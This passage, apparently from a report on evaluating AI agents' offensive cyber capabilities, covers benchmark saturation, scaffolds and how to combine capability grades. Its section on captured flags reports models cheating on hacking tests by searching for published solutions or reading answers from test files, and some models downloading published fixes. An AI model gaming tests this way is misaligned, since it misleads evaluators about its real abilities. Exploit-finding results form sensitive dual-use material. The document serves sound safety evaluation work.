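| Recovery | Repeats a failed command or gives up | Repairs its own code but stays too long on a promising dead end | Works out why an approach failed and uses that to choose another |

Help Net Security reports that the agents in the Zero Energy tests showed several signs from the right-hand column, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

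An agent may rate high on one row and middle on another, and its success rate will not show on which row it is weaker. In one test, Anthropic gave models crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after the testers removed the two most exploitable bugs. Based on a few logs, Anthropic suspects that the model had correctly identified those two bugs but could not exploit them, and that it explored the others more deeply once they were gone. If so, the model judged well where to look but recovered poorly when its attempts failed.

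### Comparing models with and without reasoning

Capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) are a natural test of reasoning ability because most of them take several steps and the hidden string gives an objective check. Evaluators most often cite Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions. It measures each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it. CTFs are easier to reason about than real targets in one respect, because the player knows that a solution exists.

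The Shanghai laboratory ran 18 models on Cybench. Each agent had a Linux machine with hacking tools, one run per task, 30 messages and three chances to submit the answer. Five pairs of results allow a comparison of scores with and without reasoning. Three pairs each show the same model with thinking on and off, and two show closely related models of which only one is labelled a reasoning model. The table also shows scores on SecBench, which tests knowledge, and GAIA, a set of general questions that require web browsing, file handling and code. Each cell gives the score without reasoning first.

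| Pair | Cybench tasks solved, of 40 | SecBench, % | GAIA, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, thinking off and on | 0 → 2 | 87.5 → 88.4 | 12.7 → 13.3 |
| Qwen-3-32B, thinking off and on | 2 → 7 | 88.2 → 91.6 | 33.9 → 26.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 8 → 9 | 91.1 → 91.1 | 56.4 → 60.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 1 → 4 | 91.1 → 88.2 | 13.3 → 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 4 → 10 | 90.9 → 91.0 | 20.0 → 50.3 |

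The reasoning version solved more tasks in all five pairs. In total, the reasoning versions had 32 solves in 200 attempts, compared with 15 in 200 for the other versions. If reasoning made no difference and each pair were equally likely to favour either version, all five would favour reasoning only once in 32 times. This calculation slightly overstates the evidence because the pairs share the same 40 tasks. The Claude pair differed by one task, which could easily be luck.

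Better knowledge does not explain the gains, since the SecBench scores barely changed. Better tool use might explain part of DeepSeek's gain, because R1 also did far better on GAIA. It is a less likely explanation for Qwen-3-32B and QwQ-32B, which solved more CTFs than their counterparts despite lower GAIA scores. The 30-message limit is a bigger problem for the comparison, because a model with thinking on can do much more work per message. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the extra computation.

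The laboratory also concluded that the agents could not correct themselves, because 83 of the 90 successful answers were right on the first submission. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an agent could make and repair several mistakes before submitting anything. The hidden string in a CTF usually has a recognisable format, so a solver tends to know when it has found it. The failed runs are more informative. Some agents used up their messages moving from one idea to another, which the laboratory calls "cautious yet disoriented". Others submitted three wrong answers based on a complete but faulty solution. The mid-to-high-capability models were especially prone to this, so a more capable agent's failures may look more convincing.

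The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports a strong correlation between reasoning and CTF success but gives no coefficient. Its CTF section appears to summarise the 2025 experiments, so it adds little independent support for the correlation or the finding about self-correction. A correlation across models is also less persuasive than the pairs, because models that reason well tend to be newer and better at most things.

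The new evidence in that edition comes from PACEbench, a set of 32 environments built around real, published flaws. Four of the ten models in the results were labelled as reasoning models, and they took the top four places, though fourth place was only just ahead of fifth, at 0.170 against 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1. The text and the table are inconsistent about whether any model got past the defended targets, but the top four are the same either way. No model scored above 0.133 on tasks that required breaking into one machine to reach the next. Some agents got into the first machine but then planned poorly, failing to use what they had learned there or losing sight of the overall goal.

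### Adding a reasoning step to the scaffold

Reasoning can also come from the scaffold. *RedTeamLLM* (Challita and Parrend, 2025) describes an agent built from GPT-4o in which one session of the model analyses the situation and writes a plan, and another carries it out in a terminal. The output of each command goes back to the planning session. The agent was tested on five practice machines from the easy category of a public collection, five times per machine with the planning session and five times without it.

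The planning session improved the agent's progress on four of the five machines, and on two of them raised the number of completed steps from one to four. Without it, the agent kept returning to the same thoughts, changed strategy abruptly and often stopped to ask for permission. Stopping to ask for permission is a failure of autonomy, so changing one component affected both reasoning and autonomy.

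The effect on tool calls, mostly terminal commands here, was mixed. They fell by 37 to 68 per cent on four machines but rose by 291 per cent on the fifth, CTF4, where the agent got slightly further. On another machine, CewlKid, the agent made fewer calls but got no further. The number of commands alone is therefore a poor sign of reasoning. An agent may use few commands because it chose them well, or many because it got far enough to have more to do.

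The savings are also smaller than they look, because Challita and Parrend counted only the commands. Across the experiment, the planning session made about as many calls to the model as the session that acted. If each action needs one planning call, the planning session reduces the total number of calls only if it more than halves the number of actions. A 37 per cent fall in actions would increase calls by 26 per cent (2 × 0.63 = 1.26), while a 68 per cent fall would cut them by 36 per cent (2 × 0.32 = 0.64).

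This experiment was early and small. Challita and Parrend judged progress by the best of five runs, which doesn't show how often the agent did badly, and all five machines were easy. GPT-4o is also much weaker than the models of 2026, which do much of this planning without a separate session.

### How Cybench stopped separating the best models

The 2025 experiments were informative because the models failed most of the tasks, but that changed quickly. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that in the first Cybench results, from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score without hints, at 17.5 per cent. According to Irregular, the top score rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025, mostly in the second half of 2025. In 2026, Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 Cybench tasks, and it solved every task every time. Anthropic no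 longer considers the benchmark informative about frontier models.

A benchmark is saturated when the differences between the top scores are too small to distinguish from measurement error. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) compares the gap between the leading models' scores with the uncertainty in that gap. On one mathematics benchmark, the gap was 1.0 percentage point and the uncertainty about 3.4 points, for a ratio of 0.30.

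The same calculation works for Cybench results in *CT0* (2026), where a model called alias3 solved 28 of 33 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 27. If the tasks are independent and both models have a true success rate of about 83 per cent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.83 × 0.17 / 33) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points

The actual difference is 3 points, so the ratio is about 0.33. These results cannot show which model is better.

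Part of the saturation comes from generous scoring. In those runs, a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. A model with a 45 per cent chance on every attempt would score 1 − 0.55³, or about 83 per cent. *CT0* therefore uses a stricter version that breaks the 40 tasks into 171 subtasks and allows one attempt at each on a small budget. The strongest model in that comparison scored 56.1 per cent, which leaves room for improvement. However, the subtasks guide the agent through the problem. An agent asked "which file contains the flaw?" does not have to work out that it should look for a file, so the stricter version tests planning less.

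Cybench remains useful for weaker models. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four models solved 17 to 27 per cent of its tasks, even with ten attempts at each. Some kinds of CTF remain difficult even for the best agents. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) lists new mathematical cryptography, unusual program logic and race conditions (flaws that depend on the exact timing of events). A remembered technique is less likely to be enough in these areas.

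### Flags captured without reasoning

An agent can also capture a flag without solving the problem. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited the log of every run. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating. For example, models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test system's files. Excluding the cheated passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 to 26.1 per cent.

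Kouremetis notes that NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of Cybench logs. NIST's figure may cover failed runs as well as passes, in which case it is not directly comparable with Kouremetis's. But Kouremetis's cheated passes make up 15.4 per cent of all runs (41.5 − 26.1), still about 50 times NIST's rate. The tasks and set-ups were different, so the rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to the rate on another. Strict instructions reduced the cheating but did not end it.

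Cheating on a test can itself take reasoning. Copying a published solution shows only that the model can search, but working out where a test system stores its answers takes some of the same skill as an attack. Testers grading reasoning have to read the logs to tell these cases apart.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined how six models attempted four sets of CTFs. Agents reached the stage of exploiting a flaw in 89 per cent of genuine solves but only 42 per cent of shortcuts. Trying many techniques was a poor sign of ability. Agents used the widest range on Cybench, with a median of nine, but recovered the flag there in only 36 per cent of runs, the lowest rate of the four sets.

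Logs also remain useful after a benchmark is saturated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the way models solve easy tasks helps predict how they will do on harder ones. But the method relies on data from earlier models, so it can fail when a new model works differently.

### FrontierCyber and unknown flaws

Another way to deal with saturation is to set problems that nobody has solved. Irregular released the first version of its FrontierCyber benchmark in June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026). The targets are real phones, databases, hosted services and networks, most with their normal defences in place. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look.

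Each challenge in Irregular's *FrontierCyber* specifies the system under attack, the goal, and the agent's starting position, including its tools and budget. For example, the agent might start as an ordinary app on a phone and have to read a file that the app isn't allowed to access. It succeeds if it recovers a hidden value that it could obtain only by breaking the system's security. Every model gets the same starting position and goal but can take any route.

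Scoring is harder than in a CTF because nobody knows in advance how difficult an unsolved problem is. Irregular estimates the difficulty from factors such as the strength of the defences, how closely other researchers have examined the code and how many flaws an attacker would probably need to combine. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, then checks its estimates against the models' results.

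Agents can also earn partial credit. In one phone challenge, Irregular installed an app with a unique name that a model could not legitimately find through a web browser. If a model starts with access only to the browser and the name appears in its working, it has probably got past the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the goal. Human experts review the cases that automatic checks cannot settle.

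Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the result of work with OpenAI, compares that model with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Unlike Cybench, this benchmark clearly separates two strong models. Its difficulty bands are less convincing, because both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on Medium or Hard ones. A model's total is therefore more reliable than a claim that it "reaches the Hard level". Both models failed every Elite challenge, which suggests that the top band is harder than the rest.

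GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices, including a database system, a browser component and a phone. For the phone, it studied how the relevant parts of the system worked, tested its idea on data it had created, and used the exploit on the target only after the test had worked. This is close to the high grade for hypotheses in the illustrative table. However, for the browser result, Irregular had turned off a protective layer that an attacker would normally also have to defeat.

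Finding an unknown flaw is better evidence of reasoning than solving a published exercise because the model has no write-up to remember. Irregular points out that when a flaw is public, a success can mix reasoning with recall. Some FrontierCyber challenges deliberately use old software with known flaws, and the total of 86 includes challenges with known and unknown flaws. That total measures how often GPT-6 Astra could attack a realistic system, and only some of those successes required finding an unknown flaw.

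A challenge can also become easier over time, because a flaw that nobody knew about in June may have a published explanation by September. Irregular's rules therefore require testing models on the same version of the benchmark at the same time.

Even a real discovery can result partly from persistence or familiarity with similar bugs. An agent that tries thousands of inputs may find a flaw without much insight, and evaluators could check its log to see whether it had a reason for trying them. The gains were also uneven across Irregular's other tests. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59 per cent on long, multi-stage scenarios, against 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scored almost the same on evading defences, at 52 and 51 per cent.

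## Grades of tool use

During an attack, an AI system might use network scanners, password crackers, debuggers and the command line. It might reason correctly that a server is running an outdated program, but fail to confirm this because it gives the scanner an option that doesn't exist.

### Four abilities

Tool use covers at least four abilities: calling a tool correctly, choosing the right one, combining several, and building or repairing one. A tester can score each from the log of an agent's actions. The measures in this table are illustrative.

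| Ability | What to look for in the log | Possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Calling | Whether the tool accepts the command and its options | Share of calls accepted, or steps needed to correct a rejected call |
| Choosing | Which tool the agent picks when several would run | Share of choices that could have answered the agent's question |
| Combining | Whether a result from one tool reaches the next command that needs it | Share of results carried over correctly |
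| Building or repairing | What the agent does when a tool is missing or broken | Share of new or repaired tools that work when the tester runs them |

Suppose an agent makes 40 calls on a practice network, and the tools accept 36 of them. It picks a suitable tool at 7 of the 10 points where it has a real choice, carries over 3 of 5 results, and repairs 1 of 2 broken tools. Its four scores are 90, 70, 60 and 50 per cent. Pooling all 57 events would give 82 per cent, because routine calls outnumber the other events. The repair score is based on only two cases, so a tester who cares about repair would have to break more tools on purpose.

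Tool calling is the easiest ability to score automatically. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) proposes measuring the rates of rejected and invalid calls, the share of calls that succeed, and the time an agent takes to recover from an error. Models used to differ sharply in this ability. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024) reports that earlier downloadable models could not follow the formatting needed to carry out attacks. By mid-2024, the newest downloadable models matched a leading proprietary model at simple attacks on known flaws. Irregular found that models from late 2025 usually wrote correct commands, so this ability probably no longer separates the strongest models.

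An agent's choice of tool needs to be assessed by a judge, because an unsuitable tool may still run without errors. The judge should take the agent's aim as given. If an agent runs a web scanner because it wrongly believes the target is a web server, the mistake is in its reasoning rather than its choice of tool. The number of tools available also matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80 to 100 per cent with the same model.

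An agent can use each tool well and still fail to combine them. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a benchmark, PentestEval, on which success over a whole penetration test fell to 31 per cent or less even when scores for individual stages were high. Poor planning could also cause this drop, so the tester has to check whether the agent failed to carry a result from one tool to the next or had no plan for using it.

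One example of building a tool comes from fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it misbehave. To fuzz one function in a software library, somebody first has to write a small program that passes inputs to that function. *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) describes five agents that write these programs, fix the errors that stop them compiling, and improve them. Each program takes about 10 minutes and costs about $3.20. The programs exposed three bugs in libraries that an established fuzzing project already covered. A tester can score such a tool by whether it compiles and how much of the target's code it reaches.

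Building can also mean preparing an environment to run the target in. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) notes that an agent can find the right settings for emulating a system and set up the test environment for a human analyst. Agents on AISI's hardened range also built their own tools. Even ordinary CTFs require some skill at building. In the logs behind *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, agents mostly exploited targets by writing and running a script that solved the challenge, except on web tasks.

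### Why the number of tool calls misleads

The number of tool calls in a log depends on how an agent divides up its work. One agent may check 1,000 addresses in a single call by running a script, while another makes a separate call for each address.

The scaffold can change how many tool calls a model makes without improving its results. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on everyday computer tasks in five scaffolds. Models made 59 per cent more tool calls in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than they averaged across the scaffolds, yet Claude Code had the lowest average pass rate (42.9 per cent, against 45.2 per cent for the highest). The effect was strongest for the three OpenAI models, which made about two and a half times their usual number of calls in Claude Code and scored roughly 4 to 8 percentage points below their averages.

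Counting tool calls by type does little to distinguish genuine solves from shortcuts. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* measured the probability that a score based on the mix of tools in a run would rank a random genuine solve above a random shortcut. The result was between 0.49 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. A detector that looked for suspicious keywords in the command that revealed the flag did no better, marking 28 per cent of genuine solves and 29 per cent of the others. For example, a command that prints the readable text in a program may be part of a careful analysis, or it may reveal a flag that the puzzle's author left exposed. To tell which, a tester has to read what came before the command and what it returned.

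### A small model in a large pipeline

Every tool call passes through the scaffold, which determines what tools the model can use and how much of their output it receives. The scaffold may also correct a malformed command, retry a failed one, or run a fixed series of tools without input from the model. This makes it hard to tell whether a grade for tool use reflects the model's ability or the scaffold's.

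In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case. The model they used, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, is tiny by current standards, with 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws in it, each of a different type. They also included safe uses of dangerous functions to fool tools that only search for keywords.

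The full pipeline used seven agents built on this model, over three rounds. In the first phase, the agents examined the source code with the help of pattern searches. In the second, the pipeline fuzzed the running program under AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program misuses memory. The full pipeline took about four minutes on an ordinary laptop and found all nine flaws.

Riegler and colleagues then ran the model on the same program without three hand-built parts:

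- **Seed inputs:** people had written starting inputs for the fuzzer, which the pipeline then varied. Without them, the model had to invent its own.
- **Pattern searches:** this layer searched the source code for text typical of dangerous operations.
- **Label correction:** this step assigned the pipeline's findings to the right categories in a standard catalogue of software flaws.

They scored this stripped-down version in two ways. Under crash verification, a flaw counted only if the model wrote an input that caused a crash AddressSanitizer detected. Under citation verification, a flaw counted if the model pointed to the right line of source code.

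| Configuration | Flaws found, of 9 |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 9 |
| Without hand-built parts, by cited line | 2 |
| Without hand-built parts, by crash | 0 |

Of the six lines the model cited, two contained planted flaws, and it named the type of flaw correctly for only one. Its inputs for the fuzzer included placeholder text and unfinished commands. It had AddressSanitizer to check its inputs, but it could not write any that triggered a flaw. On the scale of four abilities, the model failed to call a tool correctly, even though its pipeline had a perfect score.

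A breakdown of the full pipeline's findings supports the same conclusion. The seed inputs and pattern searches account for seven of the nine flaws, and a specialised search for risky arithmetic found the eighth. The ninth, a password written into the code, was the only flaw credited even partly to the model, and another search had also found it.

### What the experiment cannot show

Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect score means little by itself. They developed the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws, so it was fitted to this program. One early version reported a false 100 per cent because it read the names of the flaws from comments in the code. They rely instead on the difference between the two configurations' scores, since the model and the target were the same in both.

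That gap is also less exact than it looks. The three parts were removed together, so the totals do not show how much each contributed. The scoring also differed, since the full pipeline got credit for anything that any component found, while the stripped-down version got credit only for the model's own work. A hard-coded password does not crash a program, so no system could have scored nine out of nine through crash verification. Results also varied by chance, and the same configuration could cite anywhere from none to four of the planted flaws in different runs.

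The comparison has no third arm that runs the pipeline without the model. The breakdown suggests that the pipeline alone would have found most or all of the flaws, but the model wrote some of the variations used in the fuzzing phase, so only a test could confirm this.

The experiment by Riegler and colleagues shows that a tester can badly overrate a model by crediting it with everything its pipeline finds. It does not show that scaffolds matter more than models in general, because they used a single model and cannot tell whether a larger one would have found the flaws without help.

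### How much scaffolds matter for stronger models

Riegler and colleagues cite AgentFlow, a system that designs scaffolds automatically, for evidence about a much stronger model. The AgentFlow researchers compared publicly ranked scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. Pass rates ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent with the same model in every scaffold. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, according to Aktagon's *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a summary of the AgentFlow paper.

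AgentFlow represents a scaffold as a network of agents, each with its own role, instructions and tools. It proposes a change to the scaffold, runs the new version, and uses the errors and program output to decide what to change next. This raised Opus 4.6's score from 35.2 to 84.3 per cent. Fixes to the tools and to the coordination between agents contributed 28.8 points of the gain, specialist agents and retries 15.8, and running several agents in parallel 4.5. The score was 12.4 points lower when the researchers stopped AgentFlow from changing the tools, and 32.5 points lower when they stopped it from changing the instructions. Much of a scaffold's benefit therefore comes from things other than tool use in the narrow sense.

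AgentFlow also worked on a real target, the Chrome browser. Using a different model, Kimi K2.5, it found ten zero-days, all confirmed by Google's reward programme. Riegler and colleagues note that this took a cluster of 192 graphics processors running for seven days, which few attackers could afford.

The range from 20 to 80 per cent depends entirely on its two most extreme entries, so one badly built scaffold could account for the bottom. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a narrower range for the same model and benchmark, from 58.0 to 76.4 per cent. Terminal-Bench is also not a hacking test, and some of its tasks were faulty. A revision in May fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, after which Opus 4.6 in Claude Code improved by 12.1 per cent (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

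Studies of widely used scaffolds find smaller differences. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds on software repair tasks, then repeated identical runs to see how much scores varied by chance. No scaffold was consistently best, and switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about as many tasks as a rerun did. Most of the differences they could measure precisely were within 5 points. However, the OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one model and 14 points above one of them with another model.

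Koc and colleagues found that the model accounted for 95.7 per cent of the variation in their pass rates and the scaffold for 0.36 per cent, with the rest due to particular pairings of the two and to chance. The comparison included some very weak models, which made the model's share larger. Among the five best models, the model's share fell to 65.6 per cent and the scaffold's rose to 16.5 per cent.

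Zhang and colleagues argue that, on long tasks, the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model among comparable frontier models. The *ShellBench* figures do not support this, even for the top five, but the typical *ShellBench* run lasted only one to three minutes.

The closest evidence on hacking comes from Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*. They ran GPT-5 in three general coding agents, testing each agent twice on all 104 web hacking challenges in the XBOW benchmark.

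| Coding agent | Solved in first pass | Solved in second pass | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | $12.00 |

Codex was clearly ahead, but it cost more than twice as much to run, so part of its lead may come from using more tokens. Pi's two passes differed by 12 challenges, the same as the difference between Pi and Codex in the first pass, so a single run of each could easily have given the wrong size for Codex's lead.

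Specialised hacking scaffolds can still improve results. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* reports that one, CHECKMATE, improved success by more than 20 per cent with the same model. But Dhakal and colleagues found that newer GPT models also did substantially better than older ones in the unmodified Codex scaffold, and that adding security instructions to it did not help. *Cochise* (2026) similarly reports that researchers replaced complex penetration-testing scaffolds with simpler ones as models improved, though complex scaffolds still help small models.

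These results are reasonably consistent. The choice of scaffold matters most when the model is weak or one of the scaffolds is poor. With a strong model, results usually differ much less between competent general-purpose scaffolds, although some pairings of model and scaffold produce odd results that testers would struggle to predict.

### Minimal scaffolds and best scaffolds

Models are much easier to compare when they are all tested in the same minimal scaffold. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this on Cybench, giving each model only a command line, Python and a way to submit answers. Success then depends mostly on the model, although some models may suit that scaffold better than others.

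Testing a model with a minimal scaffold understates what an attacker could do with it. Riegler and colleagues point out that a developer's test gives a lower bound on ability, because someone with a better scaffold or more computing power may get more out of the same model. Attackers have already connected hacking tools to a coding agent.

Testing a model with the best available scaffold comes closer to measuring what a capable attacker could achieve, but the result partly reflects the work of the people who built the scaffold. It can also overstate the threat from ordinary criminals, who may lack the skill to build one as good. Riegler and colleagues accept that their pipeline took months of expert work, but reply that well-resourced attackers do not face this barrier and that anyone can use a scaffold once somebody publishes it.

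The best scaffold also changes quickly. *MetaVul* (2026) describes an automated search for better scaffolds for finding vulnerabilities, with the winners tested on code not used in the search. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) concludes that the best scaffold for hacking combines several others, so a tester who picks the strongest single scaffold may underestimate the system. A newer model in a standard scaffold can also outperform an older one in a specialised scaffold. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 87.6 per cent on the revised Terminal-Bench in the standard Terminus 2 scaffold, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). This is above the 84.3 per cent that Opus 4.6 scored in the scaffold AgentFlow designed for it, though the corrected tasks may explain some of the difference.

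Evaluators can use both kinds of test. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes running models in a common baseline scaffold and, where available, in the developer's preferred scaffold. Zhang and colleagues recommend either using the same scaffold for every model or testing each model in several and reporting how the results vary. Suppose, for example, that testing in several scaffolds shows model A scoring 50 per cent in a minimal scaffold and 55 per cent in an elaborate one, while model B scores 40 and 70 per cent. Model A is better at working without help, but model B would be more useful to an attacker who has the elaborate scaffold.

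Testing every combination is expensive, so evaluators should choose scaffolds according to what the grade is for. A fixed minimal scaffold suits comparisons between models or over time. To argue that a model is safe, evaluators need to test it with the strongest scaffolds that a plausible attacker could obtain, and test it again when better ones appear.

### What to report with a grade

Evaluators should report the model, scaffold, tools and token budget with every grade. They should also give the scaffold's version, because popular scaffolds release more than two updates a day, according to Liu and Han. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) sets a good standard by recording digital fingerprints of its scripts, the versions of its tools, and the tokens and time that each phase used.

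The list of tools should show whether the agent had internet access. Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, and in 71 per cent of attempts DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the problem they were supposed to solve. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked access to everything except the model.

The budget can be in tokens, money or time, as long as the report gives the figure. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), for example, tests several pairings of model and scaffold with limits of 90 minutes and $10 per task. If the only limit is on cost, the report should also give the price per token, because prices change.

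Dhakal and colleagues describe their tests in enough detail to specify the conditions behind a score. GPT-5 solved 70 of 104 challenges in each of two passes when run at medium reasoning effort in Codex version 0.142.5, with its default tools on Kali Linux and a limit of $0.75 per challenge at stated token prices. If only the model's name were given, the score could have been anything from 46 to 70.

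## Combining the grades into one rating

A safety team or regulator often wants to know which of two systems is more dangerous, and three separate grades do not always make that clear. Suppose an evaluator grades two systems from 0 to 4 on autonomy, reasoning and tool use. System A scores 4, 1 and 4, which means it works alone for long periods and handles tools very well but gets stuck on unfamiliar problems. System B scores 3, 3 and 3. The evaluator can add the grades, multiply them, take the lowest or leave them separate, and each method assumes something different about how the properties work together in an attack.

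### What each rule assumes

Adding the grades lets strength in one property make up for weakness in another at a fixed rate. Both systems total 9 because A's extra levels in autonomy and tool use cancel the two levels it lacks in reasoning. Anthropic's risk score for attackers is also a sum.

Multiplying the grades assumes the properties amplify each other, so better tool use adds more to the attack potential of a system that reasons well. The products are 16 for A and 27 for B. A zero for any property makes the rating zero.

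Taking the lowest grade as the overall rating assumes that a system can do no more than its weakest property allows. Under this rule, system A rates 1 and system B rates 3, and no improvement in A's tool use would raise its rating.

An evaluator who does not combine the grades assumes much less. One system can still rank above another if it is graded at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. Neither A nor B meets that condition, so the evaluator reports both sets of grades and does not rank the systems.

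The first three rules belong to one family, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses to score general intelligence. For grades a, r and t, the family is:

M(p) = ((a^p + r^p + t^p) / 3)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1, M is the ordinary average, which ranks systems in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, which ranks them in the same order as the product. As p falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the lowest grade. B scores 3 at every value of p, while A scores 3 at p = 1, about 2.5 at p = 0 and 2 at p = −1, and approaches 1 as p falls towards minus infinity. According to the paper, the average can hide a severe weakness, while the lowest grade leaves out all progress elsewhere.

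### Renumbering the levels

These calculations treat the levels as quantities, but an ordinal scale gives only their order. The evaluator could change the top level's number from 4 to 10 without any new information about either system, and the order of the levels would stay the same.

| Rule | A: 4, 1, 4 | B: 3, 3, 3 | A renamed: 10, 1, 10 | B renamed: 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 9 | 21 | 9 |
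| Product | 16 | 27 | 100 | 27 |
| Lowest grade | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Better on every axis | No | No | No | No |

The sums were tied, but A now leads by a large margin, and the order of the products reverses. The lowest grades keep their order, as they would under any order-preserving renaming f shared by all three axes, because the lowest renamed grade is always f(lowest grade). The "better on every axis" rule also gives the same result, because it compares only the order of levels, not the distance between them.

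*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) lists the rules that pass this test. On a shared ordinal scale, averages fail, while the lowest, middle and highest grades pass. The middle grade is 4 for A and 3 for B, so ranking by it puts A ahead under every shared renaming. Ranking by the lowest grade always puts B ahead. Neither ranking depends on arbitrary numbers, but the test can't determine which one is right.

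The lowest-grade rule also needs the axes to share a scale, so that level 3 in autonomy is comparable with level 3 in reasoning. Suppose the evaluator renames only the reasoning levels, from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 5, 6, 7, 8. A's grades become 4, 5, 4 and B's become 3, 7, 3, so A now has the higher lowest grade. Marichal and Mesiar show that when each axis has its own ordinal scale, the lowest, middle and highest grades are not meaningful ratings, and a meaningful single rating can essentially depend on only one axis. "Better on every axis" still works, because it doesn't require comparing one axis with another. An evaluator could create a shared scale by defining the levels on every axis by the performance of the same people, for example by setting level 3 at that of a working penetration tester.

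Multiplication makes more sense for measured probabilities. If a system has a 90 per cent chance of needing no help, a 40 per cent chance of finding a workable plan and an 80 per cent chance of handling the tools, and these are independent, it has about a 29 per cent chance of doing all three. Grades from 0 to 4 are not probabilities, and a system at level 4 is not necessarily twice as capable as one at level 2.

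Published schemes have the same problem. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has a scoring system for flaws in AI agents. It rates how badly a flaw could affect the agent's owner, and does not rate how well the agent could attack others, but autonomy and tools are two of its ten factors. An assessor scores each factor 0, 0.5 or 1, and the total increases the flaw's standard severity score, which runs from 0 to 10. Without mitigations, the formula is:

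final score = severity + (10 − severity) × (total / 10) × threat multiplier

An agent that scores 1 on two factors and 0.5 on the other eight has a total of 6. With the default multiplier of 0.97, a flaw with a severity of 4 in that agent gets a final score of 7.5, or "High". If the middle level were worth 0.25 instead of 0.5, the total would be 4 and the final score 6.3, or "Medium". OWASP tells users not to average the final scores because the distances between them have no fixed meaning, and the same objection applies to adding the ten factors.

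Replacing the levels with a statistical index does not fully solve this. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains that such indexes infer ability from test scores by assuming that scores rise with ability along a particular S-shaped curve. Under the usual curve, rising from 27 to 50 per cent on a test counts as one unit of ability, and rising from 50 to 88 per cent counts as two. Other curves can fit the scores equally well but give different gaps between models, so the order of the models is much more reliable than the size of the gaps.

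### Which rule suits an attack

The choice among rules that give the same result when the grades are renumbered depends on what the attacker can supply. If A works alone on an unfamiliar network, its poor reasoning is probably a bottleneck, and B is the greater threat. If a skilled hacker does the planning, A's reasoning matters much less, and its better tool use could make it more useful than B. A scaffold can also partly make up for poor reasoning, as the separate planning session in *RedTeamLLM* did for GPT-4o.

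It is therefore risky to call a system safe because its lowest grade is low. A's rating of 1 is right only if nobody makes up for its weakness. A developer arguing that a system is safe would have to show that plausible attackers can't supply the missing property through their own skill, a better scaffold or a second model.

### Why the grades rise together

The three properties also affect each other. An agent that reasons better chooses better tools, because it knows more clearly what it needs to find out. Better reasoning and tool use both let it work longer before it needs help. *PACE* (2026) makes a similar point about agent benchmarks in general. For example, SWE-Bench, a set of software repair tasks, requires planning, writing code and checking it, all of which simpler tests already measure.

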